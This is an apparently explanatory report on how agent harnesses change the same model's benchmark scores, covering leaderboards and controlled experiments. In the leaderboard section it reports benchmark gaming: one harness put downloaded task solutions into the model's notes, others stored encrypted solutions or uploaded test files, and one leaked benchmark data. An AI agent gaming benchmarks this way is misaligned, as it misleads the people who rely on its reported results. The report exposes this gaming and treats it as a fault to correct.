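# How scaffolds, tool sets and agent harnesses change what the same model does

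## What a harness is and how it turns a model into an agent

An AI agent is a large language model together with the software that lets it do work on a computer, such as editing files, running programs or searching the web. That software, called the harness, writes the model's prompts, gives it tools, manages what it reads and ends the run. Many researchers call the harness a scaffold, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, defines as "the software that operates the agent". The model is a set of weights, the numbers set during training, and two agents run the same model if they use the same weights.

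*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent as a model paired with a harness. The two are often built by different firms. Users can often put another firm's model into a harness or move a model to a different harness, and either change can affect how many tasks the agent solves.

Without a harness, a model can only receive text (many models also accept images) and return text, so it cannot open a file. When an agent "runs a command", the model writes a request in an agreed format and another program executes it. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own."

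The model also carries nothing over from one call to the next. According to Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*, the interface is stateless, so a developer sends the full conversation again with every request. When an agent seems to recall a file it opened an hour ago, the model is rereading a transcript, and the harness controls what stays in it.

### One turn of the agent loop

Harnesses differ widely in detail, but nearly all repeat the same cycle, which Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes for the company's coding agent.

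1. The harness builds the context. It puts together standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's task, and sends all of it to the model as one request.
2. The model replies with prose, with one or more tool calls, or with both. A tool call is itself a piece of structured text: the name of a tool and the arguments for it.
3. The harness reads the call out of the reply. If the reply does not fit the expected format, the harness can give up, or return an error message and let the model try again.
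4. The harness checks permission. Its rules may let the call through, refuse it or put the question to a person. After a refusal the model receives a rejection message in place of a result, and it typically tries another route or reports that it could not proceed.
5. The harness runs the tool. The model never receives the code behind the tool, only the description it got in advance and the output.
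6. The harness adds the model's reply and the tool's output to the conversation. A failure comes back in the same way: Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has the developer return the error text with a flag that marks it as an error.
7. The harness sends the longer conversation back to the model, or it stops. In Anthropic's design it stops when a reply contains no tool call, or when the run hits a limit.

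The builder has a choice at almost every step. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts context construction, tool invocation, parsing, retries, summarising and stopping as harness decisions, which leaves only step 2 to the model.

For some tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, in its own loop, before the developer receives any reply. A developer who uses these tools is therefore calling a model that already has a small harness around it.

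### The parts and what they let the model see or do

Guo and colleagues divide the harness into six components: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a state store, and a verification and governance layer. The parts that developers configure have plainer names, and most of them involve several of these components.

The **system prompt** is a block of standing instructions, placed before the task, on how the model should behave, when it should use tools and how it should format its answers. Users normally don't see it. Harnesses also add other text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file of project conventions named CLAUDE.md and some notes saved from earlier sessions, and it inserts short reminders during the work, for instance when a file has changed on disk. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that Claude may therefore follow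 a rule the user did not write.

The **tool set** is the list of actions the model can request. Each tool's name and description are part of the model's input, so adding a tool changes that input as well as what the model can do. How well a model uses a tool depends partly on its training. Claude, unlike other models, was optimised on thousands of successful runs with Anthropic's own shell and text-editing tools, and Anthropic reports that Claude calls these more reliably than a custom tool that does the same job.

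**Context management** keeps long tasks within the model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. A harness can shorten long tool outputs, drop old ones, or use context compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Compaction lets the run continue but loses some detail. The summary may leave out an instruction the user typed at the start, such as "leave the database schema alone", which is why Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a file the harness sends again with every request.

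The **control loop** is the code that runs the cycle, including its retries and checks. It might rerun the test suite before accepting an answer. In Claude Code, a developer can attach "hooks", small programs that run before or after a tool call and can block it. Hooks run outside the model's context, so only their results reach the model.

**Subagents** are additional runs of a model, each with its own context window, that handle part of the work. In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts without the main conversation and returns only its final response. This keeps a long search out of the main agent's context, but the main agent cannot inspect the intermediate steps behind the response.

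**Limits** determine how long a run can continue. A token budget caps how much text a model can read and write on a task (a token is a word or part of a word). Harnesses can also cap turns, money or time. Anthropic's developer kit sets no cap on turns or spending by default. If a run reaches a cap the developer has set, the harness returns an error status with no final answer, even if the model was close to finishing.

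**Permissions** determine which of the model's requests go ahead without a person's approval. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code's manual mode lets the model read files inside the project without approval but requires it for edits and most shell commands. Other modes leave most of these decisions to a classifier or allow nearly everything. In planning mode, the model can explore the project and propose changes without editing the source files. The permission setting can therefore determine whether the same model, given the same request, proposes changes or makes them.

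### Notation

Zhang and colleagues give a compact way to write this down. At step t the model draws its next action from a probability distribution:

`a_t ~ π_θ( · | c(s_t) )`

Here s_t is the state of the run, which is the whole conversation plus any stored memory. The harness's function c selects and formats the part of the state that the model receives. The model π_θ, with weights θ, assigns a probability to every possible reply, and a_t is the reply drawn. The environment then returns an observation o_t, such as the output of a command, and the harness combines s_t, a_t and o_t into the next state, s_{t+1}.

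Two harnesses running the same weights share π_θ but can differ in c, so at the same point in the same task they can give the model different texts and get different replies. They can also handle the same reply differently, since one may execute a request that another rejects or cannot parse. A harness also sends settings alongside the text, such as how much reasoning to do before answering. The formula omits these settings, but they change the distribution even when c(s_t) is identical.

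Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that error recovery and coherence over long tasks are properties of the harness and not of the model. That seems to go further than the notation supports. The harness determines whether an error message reaches the model, but choosing a sensible next step after reading it depends on θ, and a model that reasons before it answers can catch some mistakes within a single reply.

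The benchmark score of model M under harness H can be written B(M,H). If switching from one harness to another changed every model's score by the same number of points, the models would rank in the same order under every harness. When the change depends on the model, the scores contain a model-harness interaction, an effect specific to the combination of model and harness. Because the model samples its replies, rerunning the same configuration (one model in one harness with fixed settings and tools) can give a different score, so B(M,H) is best read as an average over reruns.

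Research on harnesses often uses two benchmarks. SWE-bench gives an agent a code repository and a real GitHub issue, then runs a test suite to check whether the agent's changes resolve the issue. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and tasks such as compiling a program, configuring a server or training a small model. Automated tests then check the final state of the machine.

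### One bug in two harnesses

mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code sit near opposite ends of the range. Epoch AI considers a standard harness like mini-SWE-agent usually enough for comparing models, and leading products like Claude Code necessary for finding out what the best agents can do.

mini-SWE-agent has a history that explains its shape. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, found that models of the time struggled in an ordinary command shell, even with changing a few lines of a file, and so they built special commands for them. A year later the same group judged that newer models no longer needed most of this. The agent class in mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is bash, the standard Unix shell. Every step simply adds to the conversation. The SWE-bench team uses it for a leaderboard meant to compare models like for like.

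Claude Code adds separate file-handling tools, compaction, subagents and the permission system. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran both harnesses and recorded their settings. The table combines their record with the two projects' documentation.

| | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | bash | bash; reading, editing and writing files; web search; subagents; others |
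| System prompt and tool definitions | about 800 tokens | about 16,600 tokens |
| Change of directory | lost after each command | carries over within the project |
| Long command output | keeps the beginning and end, 10,000 characters | reads back 30,000 characters by default, then may pass on only an excerpt or preview |
| Context window full | run ends | compaction, then the run continues |

Some entries in the right-hand column depend on the operating system or the model. Claude Code's default tool set includes two dedicated search tools on Windows but not on macOS or Linux, where the model searches through the shell instead. Anthropic requires its older models to read a file before editing it but lets newer ones skip that step under certain conditions, so changing the model can also change the harness slightly.

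Anthropic explains Claude Code with a small example in which a user wants three failing tests for a login module fixed. In the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. The model then reports that the tests pass, and the run ends because that reply contains no tool call. With a cap of two tool-using turns, the harness would have stopped before the edit.

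Under mini-SWE-agent, the model would take similar steps to make the same repair, but through bash commands. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) reproduces the first version's system prompt, which instructs the model to include exactly one bash block in each reply, containing one command or several joined together. The model would run the tests, print the two files, change the source with a text-substitution command or a short script, and run the tests again. To finish, it has to issue a command whose output starts with a fixed completion marker.

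The two runs can diverge at the first reply, because the model has read about 16,000 more tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in one than in the other. They can also diverge after the test suite runs. Suppose the suite prints 25,000 characters and the only informative error is in the middle. mini-SWE-agent cuts that part out, so the model has to guess at the error or think to run a single test by itself. Claude Code reads back the whole log, but if the command failed, it may still pass on only an excerpt, cut differently.

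To make the edit, the model can use Claude Code's edit tool, which replaces one string with another. The old string must match the file's text exactly, and it must appear only once unless the model chooses to replace every occurrence. A wrong guess about indentation therefore produces an error, and the model can correct it at once. In a shell, a substitution command whose pattern matches nothing usually finishes without an error. The file is unchanged, the tests fail again, and the model may reject a correct diagnosis because of a mistyped pattern. However, a single shell command can make the same change in forty files.

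Harnesses also differ in how they handle slow commands, such as a long test suite. In mini-SWE-agent, a command that runs too long times out, and the harness adds the error to the conversation and continues, so the model has to work around the failed command. Claude Code by default moves most such commands to the background after two minutes and gives the model the location of the output, so the model can wait for the result.

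The harnesses also differ in when they end a run. Suppose the model, halfway through fixing a bug, explains what it plans to do next but includes no command. mini-SWE-agent, as Gulati describes it, treats this as a formatting error, sends the model an error message and continues. Claude Code ends the run when a reply contains no tool call. The same reply may therefore leave the bug unfixed in Claude Code, while in mini-SWE-agent the model goes on to finish the repair.

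This bug is too small to fill a context window, but a harder one could. When the window fills, mini-SWE-agent stops, and on a benchmark the tests run on whatever it has done so far. Claude Code writes its summary and, according to Anthropic, rereads up to five of the most recently modified files that the model has read or edited. For files over 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. The model then continues with a fresh copy of the code it was just editing, but its context may no longer include a failed approach from an hour earlier, so it may try that approach again.

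## What public leaderboards show about one model in several harnesses

Most public leaderboards for agents list a model and a harness in each row. Comparing rows that share a model therefore gives a first look at what the harness does, without the expense of new runs.

The best-known case comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, the second version of the command-line benchmark, which has 89 tasks. A copy of the leaderboard from 2 April 2026, included in the blog post *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, shows Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 58.0% in Claude Code and 81.8% in ForgeCode, a third-party coding agent. Four other third-party harnesses scored between 69.9% and 75.3%. The post calls the model "a commodity" and concludes that the software around it decides the result.

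ForgeCode's score should be discounted because the Terminal-Bench team found that in several cases it had downloaded the task's solution from the internet. ForgeCode begins each task by writing a file of notes for the model, and it had put the solution in that file. The team rescored those trials. The entry stood at 79.8% on 27 April, according to Codesota's *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6*. That score would have come ninth in the archived top ten in *Terminal-Bench 2.0* by Snorkel AI, a data company that contributed to the benchmark, but the entry is absent from that list. Excluding ForgeCode, the best of the six harnesses in April was Capy, which scored 17.3 points above Claude Code.

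On the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaps are mostly narrower. In July 2026 the official Terminal-Bench board listed results for six models in both their developer's harness and Terminus 2, the benchmark's baseline harness. Members of the Terminal-Bench team ran the verified entries. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.3 points lower in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code, Opus 4.7 scored 3.6 points lower and Claude Fable 5 scored 2.7 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same in both harnesses, and the older Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.1 points higher in Terminus 2 than in Google's Gemini CLI. The board gives each score a margin of two to three points. If the margins are independent 95% intervals, only the gaps for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Pro are clearly larger than chance would produce.

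SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, has a leaderboard on which Scale AI runs models in one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% there and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues took in May 2026 from Morph, a vendor of tools for coding agents. They point out that the six leading models spanned only 4.9 points in the standard harness, about half of the 9.5 points that Opus 4.5 gained from the change of harness. That comparison depends heavily on which models count as leading. The weakest model on Scale AI's board scored 1.5% when Morph read it in September, so changing the model can still move the score by more than 40 points. Zhang and colleagues do limit their claim to models of similar ability.

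According to Epoch AI, switching harnesses can change a model's SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model. Epoch AI judges that harnesses matter more for weaker models.

The largest gaps are on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where one team runs all the agents on standardised infrastructure. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. On some benchmarks they used both a harness built for that kind of task and their own generalist harness. In results since published on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the generalist harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and OpenAI's small o4-mini from 54% to 6%.

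With 50 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 34-point drop. But SWE-agent has commands built for editing code, while the generalist harness must also handle airline customer service and reproducing scientific papers. The drop is therefore closer to the effect of using the wrong tool than to the difference between two good coding harnesses. Kapoor and colleagues warn that harnesses can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is, although they modified theirs to prevent this.

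### The ARC-AGI-3 case

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions an agent needs with a human baseline, so it is not a pass rate. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on unpublished games, both at the model's maximum reasoning effort. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 in the Standard harness, and 98.6% at a cost of $17,332 in the Provider Adapter harness.

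The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps after each move. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts the context when the conversation grows long. In the notation of the previous section, the weights θ are the same and the function c is different.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown this effect in a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much output. The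 smaller output also explains how a better score can cost less. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, ARC Prize found that it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

This is the cleanest of the leaderboard comparisons, because one organisation ran both sides and published the difference between them. But in the Standard harness, Astra's score fell from 35.2% with reasoning switched off to 17.5% at low effort, and nothing in the harness's design predicts that drop. In the Provider Adapter, every effort level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%.

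ARC Prize reports scores from both harnesses because it considers them to answer separate questions. The Standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used the Provider Adapter for Astra and the Standard harness for Sol. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

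### What else differs between two entries

On many leaderboards, entrants choose the harness and can keep adjusting it against the same public tasks until the score stops rising. Epoch AI warns that customising a harness for each model encourages this kind of tuning. On Snorkel AI's site, one of Terminal-Bench 2.0's builders called such benchmarks "very hill-climbable" and said scores had risen from 20–30% during development to about 75% in OpenAI's submissions and 80% in custom harnesses. Some of that tuning probably helps on other work too, but a leaderboard has no fresh tasks to test this.

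A few entrants went further than tuning. According to the Terminal-Bench notice about ForgeCode, one company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, and another had uploaded the test files as part of its agent's setup, which it said was an accident. Kapoor and colleagues excluded a customer-service harness from their analysis after finding that it leaked benchmark data to the model.

Few leaderboard entries are rerun with the same setup, so readers cannot tell how much a score would vary if nothing changed. The next section covers controlled experiments that measure this. The leaderboards offer some evidence because Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI has at least three published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1: 70.7% on the official board in July, and 67.1% and 65.8% in two tables on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page. That 4.9-point spread is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5.5's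 scores in Codex CLI and Terminus 2. Different versions of Gemini CLI might explain some of the spread, but the tables do not list versions.

GPT-5.5's scores vary even more depending on who runs the test. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 88.0% from OpenAI and one of roughly 81% from Anthropic, which ran the model in mini-SWE-agent. The harness may account for some of the gap of about seven points, as may any other setting that the two companies chose differently.

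Time limits can account for much of the gap in a model's scores between harnesses. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of all failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time, ranging from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code. They then gave some agents up to 32 times the normal limit. They compared Codex CLI and Terminus 2 using the same reasoning setting in both. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex CLI, and the extra time closed most of that gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

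Buchanan and colleagues conclude that the harness mainly changed the agent's speed, not what it could do. That is still a real harness effect for someone with a deadline, but it isn't what most readers infer from a 20-point gap, and it would barely show up on a benchmark with looser time limits. Token budgets raise the same problem, which a later section covers with other work on finding a model's best performance.

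The computing resources available for each task can also change a model's score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the recommended memory and processor time and killed its container, the sealed environment it runs in, if the task exceeded them. The loosest had no cap. The pass rate was 6 points higher under the loosest setting than under the strictest (p < 0.01).

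Up to about three times the recommended resources, fewer containers crashed, but the pass rate moved only within noise, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the pass rate rose because the extra resources let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python libraries. With tight memory, the container crashes during the installation, whereas a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can finish. A harness that starts extra processes or runs a heavy test suite could presumably cause the same kind of crash, although Anthropic did not vary the harness.

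Anthropic repeated the experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. It advises doubting leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the settings match. Machine resources cannot explain a gap of 17 or 34 points, but they could explain most of the gaps on the July board for Terminal-Bench 2.1 if the runs had used different machines. This is one reason it helps that a single team ran them.

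Leaderboard entries that list the same model may not have used the same weights or settings. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap the weights behind an unchanged model name without notice, and that services which resell access may serve a compressed version by default. The interface used to reach the model can also affect its score. Epoch AI cites a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark, reported by the developer MiniMax, between MiniMax's own interface and the common OpenAI-style one. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that some harnesses on Terminal-Bench set the model's reasoning effort themselves, in ways an evaluator cannot correct.

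### The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0

The benchmark can also favour one harness. In May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Some tasks depended on outside software or websites that had since changed. In others, a correct solution could not reliably finish within the memory or time allowed, or the tests rejected answers that followed the instructions. After the repair, Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points in Claude Code (about eleven tasks) but only 0.9 points in Terminus 2.

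Snorkel AI's figures cover seven models with results in both the developer's own harness and Terminus 2. The last column gives the lead of the developer's harness in points.

| Model and developer's harness | Developer's harness, 2.0 → 2.1 | Terminus 2, 2.0 → 2.1 | Lead, 2.0 → 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 58.0% → 70.1% | 62.9% → 63.8% | −4.9 → +6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 51.9% → 58.5% | 48.0% → 51.5% | +3.9 → +7.0 |
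| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | 73.3% → 79.1% | 64.7% → 68.5% | +8.6 → +10.6 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 76.0% → 77.3% | 55.1% → 54.8% | +20.9 → +22.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Codex CLI | 57.8% → 66.1% | 37.8% → 36.9% | +20.0 → +29.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini CLI | 47.4% → 56.9% | 51.7% → 54.2% | −4.3 → +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 61.3% → 67.1% | 63.0% → 70.7% | −1.7 → −3.6 |

On version 2.0, Opus 4.6 scored lower in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, than in a plain baseline harness. On version 2.1, after the tasks were repaired, the same model scored higher in Claude Code than in the baseline, so problems with the tasks had caused part of Claude Code's apparent weakness. How much they contributed to its deficit against ForgeCode or Capy is unknown, because neither appears on the 2.1 leaderboard. If ForgeCode had gained nothing from the repair, its 79.8% would now be 9.7 points ahead of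 Claude Code, but it might well have gained too.

After the repair, the developers' own harnesses scored better relative to Terminus 2 for six of the seven models, and the already large gap for GPT-5.4 mini grew by nine points. So the faulty tasks had exaggerated some harness differences and understated others.

Much of the total change came from a handful of tasks. Five rose from pass rates of at most 15% to more than 50%, mostly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. Other repairs lowered scores. One task's pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because a broken build had left the old tests with nothing to compare against, so they had accepted wrong outputs.

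It is less clear why Claude Code gained so much more than Terminus 2. Buchanan and colleagues note that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so a weak agent had little to gain. That fits the result for GPT-5.4 mini in Terminus 2, but not the result for GPT-5.4 in the same harness. GPT-5.4 began at 55.1% and gained nothing, while Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI began lower and gained 9.5 points.

An earlier audit by Z.ai, a Chinese model developer, found that some task environments lacked a standard Linux package, which made Claude Code crash. Buchanan and colleagues report that Z.ai's environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Version 2.1 deliberately makes no changes to suit a particular harness, so some similar incompatibilities may still affect its scores.

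Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, and the ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The old leaderboard was therefore a decent guide for choosing among whole agents. Score gaps between harnesses running the same model are less reliable, because the faults can affect the two scores unequally.

### Why there is no typical gap

Leaderboards are good evidence that large same-model gaps occur, but poor evidence of how large a gap to expect, because nobody sampled the pairs to measure that. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collected 64 same-model pairs from nine benchmarks and found a median gap of 15.6 points, with 70% of the pairs at 10 points or more. Most pairs came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where the comparison is often between a specialised harness and a generalist one. For pairs from the SWE-bench submissions, Donahue took each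 model's lowest-scoring and highest-scoring systems, which necessarily raises the median.

The median gaps for single benchmarks are more useful, ranging from 31 points on SWE-bench Verified Mini to 8 on a web-browsing benchmark where, by Donahue's account, harness designs have converged. Donahue also argues that gaps do not shrink as models improve, based on a slight upward slope across 44 pairs. The Terminal-Bench results make this hard to generalise, because Codex CLI's lead over Terminus 2 fell from 22.5 points with GPT-5.4 to 5.2 with GPT-5.5 on the same version of the benchmark. If GPT-5.5 hit the time limit less often, that alone could explain much of the drop.

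Newer leaderboards offer fewer comparisons of the same model in different harnesses. When Terminal-Bench released version 3.0, each model in its results chart appeared once, in a single harness. Version 4.0, from August 2026, used Anthropic's method to set memory and processor limits and gave every task eight hours. Terminal-Bench now also requires new runs whenever the agent's environment changes. These changes should remove some of the confusion over time limits and hardware, but they do not add a second harness. On SWE-bench Pro, according to Morph, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 had no score in the standard harness as of September, so any numbers for them came from their developers. ARC Prize, by contrast, has committed to publishing results from both of its harnesses from now on.

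## Controlled experiments that swap the whole harness

Leaderboards mix the effect of the harness with differences in time limits, hardware and tuning. In a controlled experiment, one team runs the same models in several complete harnesses on the same tasks, which removes most of those differences. Several teams did this in 2026, and their main conclusions conflict. Some found that the harness matters more than the model, while others could hardly distinguish the effect of changing the harness from the variation between repeated runs of the same agent.

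### The thesis that the harness matters more

Zhang and colleagues make the most explicit case for the harness. Their "Binding Constraint Thesis" holds that on long tasks, among frontier models of similar ability, scores often vary at least as much with the harness as with the model. To make this measurable, they split the variance of the benchmark scores B(M,H) into three parts:

`Var[B(M,H)] = Var_M[ E_H B(M,H) ] + Var_H[ E_M B(M,H) ] + Var(model × harness)`

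The first part is the variance between models after averaging each model's scores over all the harnesses. The second is the variance between harnesses after averaging each harness's scores over all the models. The third, the model-harness interaction, is the remaining variance.

According to the thesis, the harness and interaction parts together exceed the model part. Counting the interaction toward the harness favors the thesis, since the interaction depends on both the model and the harness and could equally be counted toward either.

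Zhang and colleagues' claim does not cover short tasks or comparisons in which one model is far stronger than the others. They say an experiment would prove them wrong if it varied both models and harnesses, on long tasks and with comparable models, and found that the model accounted for more of the variance than the harness. They concede that nobody has a clean test of whether models are comparable, because the leaderboards people use to judge this also depend on harnesses. Picking models with nearly equal scores also makes the model's share of the variance small before the experiment starts.

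Their own experiment used GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which scored almost the same on a public coding leaderboard in April 2026. Each model attempted 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice in each of three purpose-built harnesses. The minimal harness kept the full history and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one compressed the history, shortened the tool descriptions and retried failed calls. The full one also checked each step, detected loops and could roll the agent back to an earlier state. The table gives the average pass rates.

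| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

By the formula, the model accounts for about 3% of the variance in this table, the harness for 88% and their interaction for 9%. Zhang and colleagues instead report that harness variance is 7.8 times model variance, with the interaction included in both. They also point out that the ranking of the models changes with the harness, and a different model does come first in each. But three of the six reversals they count depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt in 200.

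The result shows that a harness can matter more than the choice among three similar models. It is weaker evidence about the harnesses people choose between in practice, because Zhang and colleagues designed theirs to differ in the features that are important according to the thesis. They also set tight limits of 50 steps per task and 4,096 tokens per reply, and their logs show that agents in the minimal harness often ran out of steps.

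Those limits may have lowered every score. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps and ran nearly the whole benchmark. In their experiment, the small open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved about 68% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent. None of the nine combinations in the table scored that high, although scores from a sample of 100 tasks have an error of about five points.

Guo and colleagues argue that the harness alone does not explain even the large leaderboard gaps for Claude Opus 4.6, because an agent working in a terminal also needs a model skilled at planning and debugging.

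### Reruns as a yardstick

The same agent's score varies from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran each agent configuration ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and Liu and Han report that scores for the same configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. A 3-point gain measured in a single run may therefore be due to chance rather than the harness.

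Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with file tools and compaction. They repeated many of the runs without changing anything. Their main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted the 447 others.

They then counted flips, meaning tasks that an agent passes in one run and fails in another. On the hard tasks, rerunning the agent flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, as did swapping the harness. Swapping the model while keeping the harness flipped 26%.

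The agents' behaviour followed the same pattern. Liu and Han compared which source files two runs had edited, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The score was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 for harness swaps and 0.74 for model swaps. They also used the two Qwen models to check whether any harness reliably won particular tasks. On 12 tasks, two harnesses had different results in both rounds. The same harness won both times on five of these tasks, and the winner changed on the other seven.

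Equal flip rates do not prove that the harness has no effect, because a harness that truly solved 3% more tasks would barely change a flip rate of 13%. Liu and Han calculate that with only 45 tasks, even a 13-point difference on the hard set would be statistically significant only about half the time.

The larger set gives tighter bounds on the differences between harnesses. Liu and Han used it to make 12 comparisons of two harnesses on the same model, and in eight of them the 90% interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2, although one sends about twenty times as much fixed text as the other with every request. Liu and Han tightened their margin from 10 points to 5 after seeing that the larger set could support it, but this matters little here because they also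 report the intervals.

The results for one of their models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, show how easily a single run can mislead. In the first run on the larger set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent finished 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

Two differences were too large for the rerun explanation:

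- With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 points fewer tasks than the other two harnesses. OpenCode caps the length of a single reply and does not ask the model to continue after a cut. That ended 34 trials, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code's cap cut replies in 52 trials, but it prompted the model to go on, and only one trial ended there.
- With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. On the larger set, the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model.

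The cap is a plausible but unproven cause of the first gap. When Liu and Han raised it on 73 affected tasks, OpenCode passed 99 of 146 trials, up from 86, but the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.076). They offer no mechanism for the second gap.

Zhang and colleagues ran each of their nine combinations twice, and the two totals never differed by more than one task. If 6 to 13 outcomes in 100 flip at random, as on Liu and Han's larger set, two totals would typically differ by two or three tasks. Noise of that size could produce several of the changes in ranking, but not harness effects of 8.5 to 13 points.

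Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found similarly small gaps. They ran two models on 50 terminal tasks in each of three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands), with one run per task. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored between 48% and 50% depending on the harness, and MiniMax M2.5 scored between 38% and 46%. Only the 8-point MiniMax gap came close to being distinguishable from zero.

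### How the choice of models drives the dispute

Some of this disagreement comes from which models each team compared. Applying the variance formula to two harnesses and three of Liu and Han's models shows how. These are the average numbers of hard tasks solved, out of 45.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.5 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 |
| HY4-Preview | 25 | 22.5 |

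Take DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 first.

1. The overall average of the four scores is 30.625. The models average 23.75 and 37.5, each 6.875 away from it, and squaring that gives a model variance of 47.3.
2. The harnesses average 28.75 and 32.5, each 1.875 away, which gives a harness variance of 3.5.
3. Adding the model and harness effects to the overall average predicts every score to within 1.375 tasks. Squaring that remainder gives an interaction of 1.9.

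The model therefore accounts for about 90% of the variance, the harness for 7% and the interaction for 4%.

If HY4-Preview, a model from Tencent's Hunyuan family, replaces Opus 5.5, the two models being compared both average 23.75, so the model variance is zero. The harness variance is 1.0 and the interaction variance is 5.1, or about 16% and 84% of the total. Changing one of the two models, with the same harnesses and tasks, therefore reduces the model's share of the variance from 90% to zero.

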